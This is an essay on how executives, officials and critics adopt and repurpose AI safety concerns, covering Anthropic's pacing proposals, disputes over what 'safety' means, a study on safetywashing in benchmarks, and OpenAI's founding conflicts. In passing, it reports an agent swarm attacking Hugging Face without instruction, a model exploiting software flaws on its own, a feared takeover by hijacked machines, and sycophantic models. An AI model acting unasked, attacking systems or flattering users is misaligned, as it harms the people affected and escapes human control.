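# How competing factions in AI companies and governments adopt and repurpose AI safety concerns

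## What does it mean to repurpose a safety concern?

AI safety originally meant work to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. A small community of philosophers and computer scientists began this work. Executives, investors, security agencies and politicians now invoke AI safety too, often against one another. An exchange in Washington in September 2026 made the resulting suspicion public.

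On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that frontier developers like Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose models, had to slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. He wrote that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and that a swarm of agents belonging to OpenAI, a rival developer, had attacked the company Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek terms with authoritarian states. Anthropic took on the first step unilaterally, and Amodei called on governments to impose it on the other frontier developers. *AI's most powerful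 CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace.

When reporters asked Vice President JD Vance about AI companies' push for regulation, he agreed that AI carried risks. But he said he felt "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it seemed "a bit of a Trojan horse". According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*, he named no company and did not explain what he thought the companies hoped to gain.

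When Amodei and the heads of OpenAI renewed their appeals on 30 November, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. He argued that big labs could absorb the fixed costs of such rules but the makers of small custom models could not. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there had been no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

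Vance and Sacks were making a claim about the companies' motives. Both sides make such claims in nearly every dispute over AI policy, and the claims are hard to test without some agreement on what the original concern was and what would count as misusing it.

### Where the concern came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its best-known statement in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue a badly specified goal very competently, and that its makers might have no chance to correct the mistake. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei co-wrote, turned the worry into a research agenda for people who build machine learning systems. It described everyday accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and said little about extinction.

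In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the eminent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were building the technology. The statement proposed no policy, so people who otherwise disagreed could all sign it and later attach the remedies they preferred.

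### Who invokes it now

Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an early account of the debate from 2023, described three groups: "doomsayers" who feared extinction, "reformers" who cared about harms already under way, and "warriors" who spoke of national security and competition with China. By 2026, this classification needs more detail.

Researchers focused on catastrophe still hold the original position, and some of them regard Anthropic as part of the problem. The blogger thezvi called the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

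Critics who focus on AI's present harms, such as Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Umoja Noble, point to discriminatory policing and hiring software, and to contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. Many of them see talk of extinction as a distraction from these harms. The objection has persisted even though chatbots have improved since 2023. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* repeated it within days of Amodei's essay.

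Accelerationists hold that AI should develop faster and that most safety limits do harm. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the start-up Inflection AI, said in 2023 that the answer to the challenges was to accelerate technology. This side also warns of a danger of its own. In a related argument, Bret Swanson of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described a centralised partnership of government and "Big AI", formed "under the guise of safety", as the ultimate threat (*Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, 2026).

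Security officials took up AI safety mostly because of cyberattacks. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, by two Wall Street Journal journalists, a senior official called it a "red flashing light" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared for the banking system. Months before his Trojan horse remark, Vance held a call with technology CEOs about the model, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. Scholars of international relations call it securitisation when officials present an issue as a threat to national survival so that exceptional measures seem justified.

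Populists on the right and the left have also taken up AI safety. In May 2026, more than 60 allies of President Trump asked him to require testing and government approval of dangerous frontier models before release. They compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation and attacked "unelected elites" for experimenting on the country, as extracts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) show. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders has taken the lead on the issue in Congress, according to *A roundtable on the rapid acceleration of AI* (Detrow, Kurtzleben and colleagues, 2026).

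Company leaders disagree about what makes AI dangerous. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) sorted the essays they published that summer into "competing theories of danger". Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta warn that a few gatekeepers will gain control of the technology. Amodei warns that powerful capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them, while Altman wants to keep the advantages of openness and add an emergency brake for the most advanced systems. Each theory roughly suits the business of the person who holds it, which is a reason to examine all of them more closely rather than reject only one.

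### Five terms

The groups on this map are camps, made up of people who share an opinion wherever they work. From here on, *faction* means a group inside a company or government that acts together to steer that institution's decisions, in opposition to other groups. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, formed a faction with Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, when they pressed Trump for more scrutiny of AI while Sacks pressed him for less.

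A *frame* is a way of describing a problem that implies who is to blame and what should be done. For example, the phrase "Trojan horse" casts the companies as the enemy and implies that what they offer should be refused.

*Repurposing* a safety concern means using it for a purpose its originators did not have, whether or not the person using it believes it. For example, a Treasury official who cites the danger of uncontrollable AI to win a bigger budget for bank security is repurposing that concern, and the result may benefit the public. Repurposing is therefore broader than safetywashing, which means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it adds little.

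*Co-optation* occurs when an institution absorbs its critics or their language without making the change they sought. A developer co-opts a critic of its release schedule if it hires her to chair a safety council and quotes her in its announcements but leaves the schedule unchanged.

*Decoupling* is the formal adoption of a policy or office while daily work goes on as before. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977, in a paper on why organisations that do very different work come to have such similar formal structures. They argued that organisations adopt the offices and procedures that outsiders regard as proper, because these bring legitimacy and resources, and then protect daily work from them by inspecting it as little as possible. For example, a company has decoupled a rule from its work if the written rule requires the safety team to approve each model, but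 the company usually asks the team only after the launch.

### Repurposing is not lying

Vance's later remarks show that he can accept that someone is sincere about AI safety and still think the rules they ask for are harmful. In the week of his Trojan horse comment, he appeared on the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, and attacked developers for building "Frankenstein" and then asking for worldwide rules. He said that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop and give other companies the tools to defend themselves. Yet he added that everyone he knew described Amodei as earnest and "not cynical", and that the campaign was "not about regulatory capture". The Tribune's *Don't build "Frankenstein" and then ask for government regulation* carried the passage.

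Amodei may also be an example of a sincere believer who repurposes. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the lead of the United States. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), his essay of 30 November, combined talks with China on safety with a firm line on export controls. Bostrom's argument was about machines escaping human control, whichever country built them, so preserving an American lead is an additional goal. But Amodei holds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so for him the lead is part of safety. Whether he is repurposing the concern depends on whether one accepts that premise, not on his honesty. Anyone who rejects it will see a safety argument used to serve industrial policy.

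A claim can be true even if the person making it stands to profit from it. Sacks's venture firm holds stakes in many AI start-ups, the kind of company he says the rules would burden, but his point about fixed costs could still be correct. Likewise, Amodei fears that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. Whether they could depends on the technology, not on Anthropic's profits.

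A speaker's motive matters partly because few legislators can check a claim about a model that only its developer has seen, so they rely on the speaker's credibility. Motive also affects the details of the law a speaker asks for. Two executives can give the same speech in favour of audits, but the one who wants to hamper competitors will then ask for a different threshold, auditor and start date.

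### Three tests of motive

Nobody can observe a motive directly, but a speaker's conduct gives some evidence of it. Relevant questions are whether the speaker held the position before they stood to gain from it, whether they keep it when it works to their disadvantage, and whether their private lobbying matches their public statements.

Amodei's general concern about safety passes the test of timing, but his specific demand for a slower pace does not clearly pass. In the November essay he cites his safety work of 2016, "long before Anthropic was founded", so the company's needs cannot explain that work. The demand for a slower pace is much more recent. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, he thought the idea "made little sense", and he came to support slowing down only once Anthropic was among the leaders. He says the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much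 about the dangers, unlike today's, which is a plausible explanation. But he also says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practice, so even a position that began without any interest behind it can come to serve one.

The same question applies to the sceptics. Some administration officials privately researched Sacks's businesses to see whether he could profit by blocking regulation, according to the report in Hindustan Times. Vance had voiced his suspicion before he answered Amodei. In February 2025, he spoke at a Paris summit over which concerns about AI's dangers had loomed, according to Fortune (2025). He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, leaders ought to ask whether the rules would benefit the people or the incumbent (video on Dailymotion).

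What a faction gives up to act on a concern is usually more telling. In mid-September TechRadar observed that none of the companies calling for restraint had named a forthcoming model that it would delay. On 30 November Anthropic named one, putting off its pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

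It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up by the delay. Amodei conceded in his notes that smaller-scale research inside the company continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic's shares, first sold to the public less than two weeks earlier, rose by more than 10% on the day of the announcement, although they were also recovering from a fall the week before. The company's choice may not have been entirely free, either. VandeHei and Allen reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their most powerful internal models too dangerous to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. thezvi, who takes the risk of catastrophe very seriously, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act by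 circumstances. Amodei's statement that the company has "given up revenue" for its mission "at many points" is his own account and needs checking case by case.

Comparing private and public conduct is hardest, because outsiders seldom learn what executives say in private. One case from the summer of 2026 is unusually well documented. Hassabis had been urging White House officials to accept an industry-funded body to set AI standards, modeled on the one that oversees American brokerage firms. Zuckerberg, Huang and Elon Musk each spoke to Trump against it, and the plan stalled. In September Musk publicly backed the direction of Amodei's call for oversight.

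Musk's two positions look inconsistent and may be. But the account of the private conversations comes from unnamed people, and the objection they describe was narrow. The three executives worried about who would sit on the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A person can want AI to advance more slowly and still distrust a regulator that his competitors would dominate. Huang and Zuckerberg were consistent, warning both the public and the president about gatekeepers, though both run companies with a great deal to lose from strict rules. Consistency is evidence that people believe what they say, but it doesn't show whether they came to believe it through reasoning or because of their business interests.

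### A worked example with invented numbers

A speech and a sacrifice are both evidence of sincerity, and a little arithmetic shows how unequal they are. The numbers below are fictional.

Suppose executives come in two types. Sincere ones would hold their position on safety even if it brought them nothing, and strategic ones hold it because it benefits them. An observer who knows nothing about a particular executive starts with a 50% estimate that he is sincere.

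The executive now gives a speech in favour of regulation. Suppose that 90% of sincere executives would give such a speech, and 80% of strategic ones. Among 100 executives of each type, 90 sincere and 80 strategic ones would speak. Sincere executives make up 90 of these 170 speakers, so the estimated chance that the executive is sincere rises from 50% to 53%. The observer learns almost nothing from the speech because most executives of both types would give it.

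Suppose instead that the executive does something costly, such as delaying a product, and that 60% of sincere executives would do it but only 10% of strategic ones. Now 60 of the 70 who act are sincere, so the estimate rises to 86%. Economists call such an act a costly signal. In general, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the ratio of the two percentages. That ratio is 1.125 for the speech and 6 for the costly act.

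| What the observer sees | Sincere executives who would behave this way | Strategic executives who would behave this way | Estimate that the executive is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech for regulation | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| A costly act | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| No costly act when the occasion arises | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| The same act once investors reward it | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The third row follows from the second. If 60% of sincere executives would make the sacrifice, 40% would not, so an executive who passes up the chance now seems less likely to be sincere, though they still may be. Repeating the speech adds little evidence. If an executive says the same thing in September and in November for the same reason, the observer can multiply the odds only once.

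Real arguments are mostly about the difference between the second row and the fourth. People who believe that six weeks is a painful loss in a close race will think that few strategic companies would accept it, so they will see Anthropic's delay as strong evidence. People who point to the continuing research and the rising share price are in effect saying that a strategic company might well have done the same, so they will see the delay as much weaker evidence. An estimate of 86% would be an estimate about the executive. The probability that AI causes a catastrophe is a separate number, which would not change even if every executive in the table turned out to be strategic.

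## Why can the word "safety" serve so many agendas?

Two people who sincerely care about AI safety can disagree about whether a model is safe because they have different harms in mind. The word has at least five common meanings. Researchers in the original tradition mean that people keep control of an AI system, even one more capable than they are. Engineers mean that the system reliably does what its makers intended and rarely fails in a way that hurts someone. Many of the staff who run consumer products mean content rules, such as whether a chatbot may produce slurs, pornography or a disputed picture. Parents' groups and many legislators mean protecting children, and OpenAI has backed a coalition of its own for that cause. Security officials mean defending against misuse, for example by a criminal who wants help with a weapon or a break-in at a bank.

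### One release, five verdicts

Suppose a company releases a new chatbot whose faults are all of familiar kinds. In tests, it always accepts correction and shutdown. It gives a wrong drug dose in one out of fifty medical answers. It refuses to write slurs. It carries on a romantic role play with a user who says she is 13. It also refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but a determined user can get around the refusal in an afternoon.

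| What "safe" means | What the evaluator looks at | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People keep control | Accepts correction and shutdown in every test | Safe, if it behaves the same way outside the tests |
| Engineering reliability | One wrong dose in fifty | Unsafe in a clinic, perhaps acceptable for drafting emails |
| Content rules | Refuses slurs | Safe |
| Child protection | Romantic role play with a 13-year-old | Unsafe |
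| Defence against misuse | Refusal fails within an afternoon | Unsafe, if the answer adds to what a criminal could find anyway |

The company can truthfully announce that its chatbot passed its safety tests, and a rival or a senator can truthfully call it unsafe.

American policy has contained the same disagreement. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compared the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The Blueprint dealt with harms that arise in normal use, such as discrimination, while the bill dealt with mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could satisfy either one and fail the other.

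Wang calls safety a "boundary object", something that different communities can work on together without agreeing on its exact meaning. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered civil rights, disruption to jobs, biosecurity and the training of models by foreign actors, all in the name of safe AI. Its drafters didn't need a shared definition of safety, and they might never have produced an order if they had waited for one. But the same looseness makes the word easy to repurpose. Wang's example is the American limits on chip exports, which are mostly about competition with China but become a safety measure if someone argues that a Chinese victory in the AI race would itself be a catastrophe.

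### Which meaning came first?

Anyone who accuses an opponent of stretching the word "safety" needs a baseline definition. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, took theirs from safety science, the discipline behind the standards for cars and industrial control systems. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Engineers can seldom remove risk altogether, so they ask whether it is acceptable for a particular use.

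The psychologist Nick Haslam uses the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. His best-known example is bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. People later applied the word to adults at work and to messages online, which Haslam calls horizontal creep because these are new kinds of behaviour. They also applied it to single or unintended acts, which he calls vertical creep because the new cases are milder.

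Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has expanded since AI arrived. It has expanded horizontally to new kinds of harm, including human extinction and systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software. It has also expanded vertically to milder harms, including anxiety and emotional dependence on a chatbot, whereas safety engineers had usually counted only severe psychological injury.

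People who fear extinction tend to see themselves as the founders of AI safety, whose term others took over. On Fearnley and Habli's account, they are newcomers to a word that engineers had used for decades. Both histories are true, because the full phrase "AI safety" belonged mainly to a small group worried about catastrophe until a few years ago, while "safety" on its own had a much older technical meaning. So each camp can point to a time when its own usage was the normal one.

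Fearnley and Habli's treatment of extinction is open to question. Death is the harm that safety engineers have always cared about most, so extinction could count as an extreme case of that old concern. Fearnley and Habli reply that the fear also extends to the loss of human agency and of people's ability to shape their future. Their selection of government papers, reports and articles shows that people use the word "safety" in all these ways, but not how often they do so or when each use spread.

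They see both benefits and drawbacks in this broadening of "safety" and do not say whether it is good or bad overall. A wider idea of safety leads risk assessors to look for harms they would otherwise have missed. It may also improve safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, because developers have to state which harms they mean. The drawbacks are quarrels within the field and a word too broad to act on. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West have a different fear, that the AI industry's looser idea of safety will displace strict standards for military systems.

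### What companies write about safety

Fearnley and Habli attribute most of the broadening in the meaning of "safety" to the technology, which can harm people in ways that older machines could not. Companies also have some influence over what the word means, because they publish so much work under that label.

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "trust", and took 25 relevant results for each company. Two of them developed the codes together, and one of the two then applied the codes to every document. They used critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how language makes some arrangements of power seem natural.

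They found that the companies spread responsibility widely, over themselves, users, governments and civil society, but rarely said who would answer for it when a model hurt somebody. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all welcomed regulation in general, but Anthropic wanted it to be as "surgical" as possible, and Google advised governments to change liability law only after thorough research had proved that existing law had failed. OpenAI wrote that it can learn only so much in a laboratory, and gave this as a reason to release models gradually and learn from their use. That is probably correct, but it also means that models are partly tested on the public.

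Anthropic compared its evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and to test flights of new aircraft. The comparison suggests rigour, but it omits that American chatbot makers, unlike American aircraft makers, did not need a regulator's certificate before selling their product.

De and colleagues conclude that the companies present themselves as the natural stewards of AI while limiting outside control. This reading is plausible but hard to test. They read only public documents, so they cannot say whether the companies behave better or worse than those documents suggest. They also did not compare the documents with those of, say, drug companies, which may spread responsibility similarly. They finished collecting documents in July 2025, more than a year before Amodei's request for outside evaluators. That request is harder to describe as a way of avoiding oversight, although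 Sacks would call it an attempt to choose the overseer.

Word counts are cruder evidence, but other researchers can check them. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) covers 424 articles from OpenAI's website, published between December 2015 and July 2025, and 180 of the company's research publications. The web articles from 2024 used "safe" and related words 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. Only 3.8% of all the web articles contained any form of the word "ethics", compared with 17.2% of the research publications. The web article that used the word most announced the hiring of a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included it. Of the 52 research articles that OpenAI had filed under "Ethics & Safety", only seven used the word "ethics" in the text.

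Wilfley and colleagues also used software to group related phrases. On the website, phrases about governance, security and transparency clustered around safety, which they call a "gravitational hub". In the research publications, these subjects were further apart. They conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, and that this favours technical and compliance staff over social scientists and the communities that AI affects.

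The study establishes that OpenAI made safety the heading under which it discussed nearly everything else, but not that it dropped the word "ethics" after once using it freely. "Ethics" was rare in every year, and its highest total was seven appearances, in 2024. The figures are also raw totals, which grow when a company publishes more. Counting words can mislead too. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly because it is also a technical term for the rule by which a program chooses its actions. An article about unfair treatment that never mentions ethics would count only towards safety.

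### Safetywashing

Once a label such as "safety" attracts respect and money, people have a reason to put it on work they would have done anyway. This is called safetywashing, after greenwashing, and neither requires a lie. A hotel that asks guests to reuse their towels may help the environment a little, and the manager may sincerely care, but the hotel also saves on laundry. People in AI ethics recall hearing the term "safetywashing" by 2018, and it spread among researchers worried about extinction from 2022. Some of them feared for sincere colleagues as much as for the public, since a person who wants to reduce the danger may spend years on a project that does nothing about it.

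One proposed remedy was a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their paper reduces the risk of extinction. Sceptics objected that a clever researcher can find such an explanation for almost any paper. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) avoided relying on explanations by testing whether scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, simply rise as models become more capable in general.

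They began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A result of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means they are reversed. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

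| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answer people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get round refusals | −31.4% |
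| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between the capability tests was 67.5%. The comparison is a little harsh on the safety benchmarks, because a combined score is less noisy than a single test. Still, the first three benchmarks in the table look much like tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were like this. A developer could raise its score on them by training a larger model, then report the result as progress on safety.

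"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" gives Google DeepMind as an example of safetywashing, which means presenting capability gains as safety progress. The company had reported results on part of a bias test called BBQ as a measure of safety, although BBQ's creators had included that part only for contrast, and scores on it correlated with capability at 76.8%. The paper attributes safetywashing to companies wanting to look responsible, researchers wanting grants, and people assuming that whatever a famous safety team publishes must be safety research.

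A benchmark can track capability and still measure something valuable, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that such properties will improve anyway as models become more capable, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't, such as sycophancy. A correlation across many models is also little evidence of how a technique affects one model. The Brier score, which compares a model's stated confidence with its results, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across models, but it can still show which of two methods makes the same model better at judging its own certainty.

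Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, which has an interest in what counts as safety research, and people there had helped build some of the benchmarks that came out well. But Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center and had the idea for the study, had also led the creation of ETHICS, which came out badly.

The correlations were found in 2024 in models such as Llama-3 70B, and they can change. Ren and colleagues thought that ANLI, an older robustness test, had probably measured something distinct from capability in earlier models before it came to track capability. They asked developers to recheck their benchmarks whenever training methods changed. Fearnley and Habli later cited the study as a reason to keep safety distinct from other good qualities, because merging them hides the trade-offs between them.

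### The technique that made chatbots saleable

A model scores well on MT-Bench by pleasing people, and safety researchers helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models to do this. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

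In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, used this method to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, with about 900 human judgements. They were working on Bostrom's problem of the badly specified goal. A good backflip is hard to define with a formula, but people recognise one when they see it. Early in 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models. Its testers preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with the same method, that November.

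One reading is that safety research worked as intended. A raw language model continues whatever text it receives. Training it on feedback makes it more likely to do what the user asked and can teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, defended it in 2023, arguing that researchers needed a basic method before they could study the harder problems, and that companies would otherwise have found another way to make their models useful.

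The other reading is that safety researchers removed the main obstacle to selling the technology, and so helped start the race that many of them now want to slow down. Ren and colleagues record a version of this criticism, called "business alignment", which holds that the preferences used in feedback training are mostly about code, summaries and copy-editing, and have little to do with human values. Some of their results fit this criticism. The chat models' confidence was less well calibrated than the raw models', with an average error 11.5% higher. The more capable chat models were also more sycophantic, but so were the more capable raw models, so feedback training cannot be the whole cause, though it can certainly make flattery worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that praised users too readily, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down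 ratings.

The two readings give the same account of what the method does but differ on how quickly chatbots would have reached the market without it, which nobody can test. Either way, a company repurposed a piece of safety research as a product feature, even though the researchers were sincere.

### One field or several?

Some people who fear extinction from AI want to use separate names for separate concerns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of the danger for well over a decade, said that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans with it are different projects that need different words. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which also focuses on extinction, advised people who are worried about deepfakes to say "deepfakes". Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, reported both views and added that nobody expects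 the American workplace safety agency, which protects workers from physical harm, to prevent discrimination and retrain the unemployed as well.

He also saw a political danger. Google's Gemini had recently produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black men, which was a failure of content rules. If the public thinks of such pictures and biological weapons as the same "safety" issue, contempt for content rules may spread to efforts to prevent biological attacks. By mid-2025 the British and American AI safety institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names, although governments also had other reasons for the change.

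Yudkowsky went further and guessed that researchers on bias were deliberately widening the term to kill off efforts to prevent extinction. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Blueprint, replied that AI safety had always been broad and that the British government had tried to narrow it in 2023. The Blueprint supports her, because it treated discrimination as a safety problem in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI safety a label worth claiming. But "always" is too strong, since Albergotti reports that researchers on bias and surveillance used to think of themselves as working in separate fields.

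Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a broad definition of AI safety for a different reason. According to Fearnley and Habli, they trace the field to systems engineering and regret that attention to extinction has overshadowed decades of work on robust and reliable systems. Someone could accept that argument without having any view on bias.

Two critics object to the word itself, however broadly people define it. In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) argues that in ordinary speech "safe" means that nothing bad visibly happens. He imagines a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons tied to her race or sex. If the system gives no reasons, she cannot prove the harm or even discover it, and its owner can go on calling it safe. He prefers transparency about the system's code, data and objectives, and about the grounds for each decision. Without it, he thinks, the label gives harmful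 systems "a veneer of safety".

Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, found a precedent in the 1940s, when the Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from lawless violence by white mobs. The political scientist Naomi Murakawa argues that this promise made lawful violence look legitimate, so reformers ended up improving police procedure while prisons grew. Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, expects AI audits to have a similar effect. Auditors would check whether software that monitors workers is accurate and unbiased, and people would stop asking whether employers should monitor workers so closely.

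Neither critic has shown that the word "safety" has had this effect on AI law. Deepak P. infers it from comparing the European Union's draft AI Act of 2021 with a press release of December 2023, which is thin evidence. The final Act bans some uses of AI, including manipulation likely to cause psychological harm, so legislators can speak of safety and still prohibit things. Chen's case rests on an analogy, and the word has sometimes helped the people he wants to help. At the time of the British summit on AI safety in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfakes. She used the summit's vocabulary to draw attention to a harm that its organisers had not made central.

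Chen would reply that she also tied the policy to "safe AI", and that this favours measures every camp can accept, such as standards and reporting requirements. Yudkowsky also has reason to fear this compromise. He wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, while Chen wants limits on the surveillance of workers. A coalition held together by the word "safety" is unlikely to agree on either.

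## How have rival groups inside AI companies used safety against one another?

An AI company is a coalition of people who want different things. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March argued that this is true of firms in general. They wrote that individuals have goals but "collectivities of people do not". A firm's apparent goal results from bargaining among managers, staff and investors, and some of the conflict always remains unresolved.

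Money alone seldom holds such a coalition together. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, stresses Cyert and March's point that leaders also win support by making promises about policy. In his example, a business school dean wins over a majority of the professors by promising to favour their subjects. The head of an AI company can likewise promise safety researchers a share of the computers, or a rule about when to stop. Colleagues can rarely enforce such a promise in court, so its value depends on whether the leader still needs their support.

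Cyert and March also expected people to slant the information they pass on to influence decisions, and expected listeners to allow for this. Arguments about safety are especially easy to slant, because few colleagues can check a claim about a danger that has not yet occurred. In each dispute, it therefore helps to ask who invoked safety, what they wanted and what power they had to get it.

### The argument that careful people must go first

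On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the message. Seven months later, Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory.

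The argument has three premises: somebody will build very powerful AI, it matters who builds it first, and we would be more careful than the people now in the lead. In 2015 the leader was DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and worried that its head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system at least as capable as people at most intellectual work.

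Anyone who accepts the argument for keeping AI out of the wrong hands can also use it against a colleague. OpenAI's founders suspected each other within two years of starting the company for that purpose. In 2017 they discussed setting up a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to control it. Two of his co-founders, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and the engineer Greg Brockman, wrote to him that the plan could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported that in the same email they asked whether Altman's wish to be chief executive came from "political goals".

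Early in 2018 Musk, who had provided most of the early money, $38 million in all, proposed taking a majority stake in OpenAI or folding it into his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board that year. OpenAI says he walked away because he did not get full control. Musk later testified that he had known of the early for-profit discussions but that Altman had assured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The 2017 email, written before there was a lawsuit to win, supports OpenAI's account of the struggle for control, but it doesn't show whether Altman gave Musk that assurance.

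### The departures that produced Anthropic

OpenAI's founders knew that a company started for safety might become just another competitor in the race to build AGI. Their 2018 charter addressed this risk with what is known as the merge-and-assist clause. Under this clause, OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project with similar values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first.

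Dario Amodei, who then helped lead research at OpenAI, tried to protect that clause while the company negotiated its first investment from Microsoft in 2019. He gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. He told the New Yorker that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and had a colleague confirm it. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes this account and adds that Altman says he does not remember the exchange.

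Altman needed his senior researchers to support the deal and gave them a commitment about policy in return, which is the kind of "side payment" Cyert and March described. Amodei had no vote that could hold Altman to the commitment, but he could leave. He and six other senior people from OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021.

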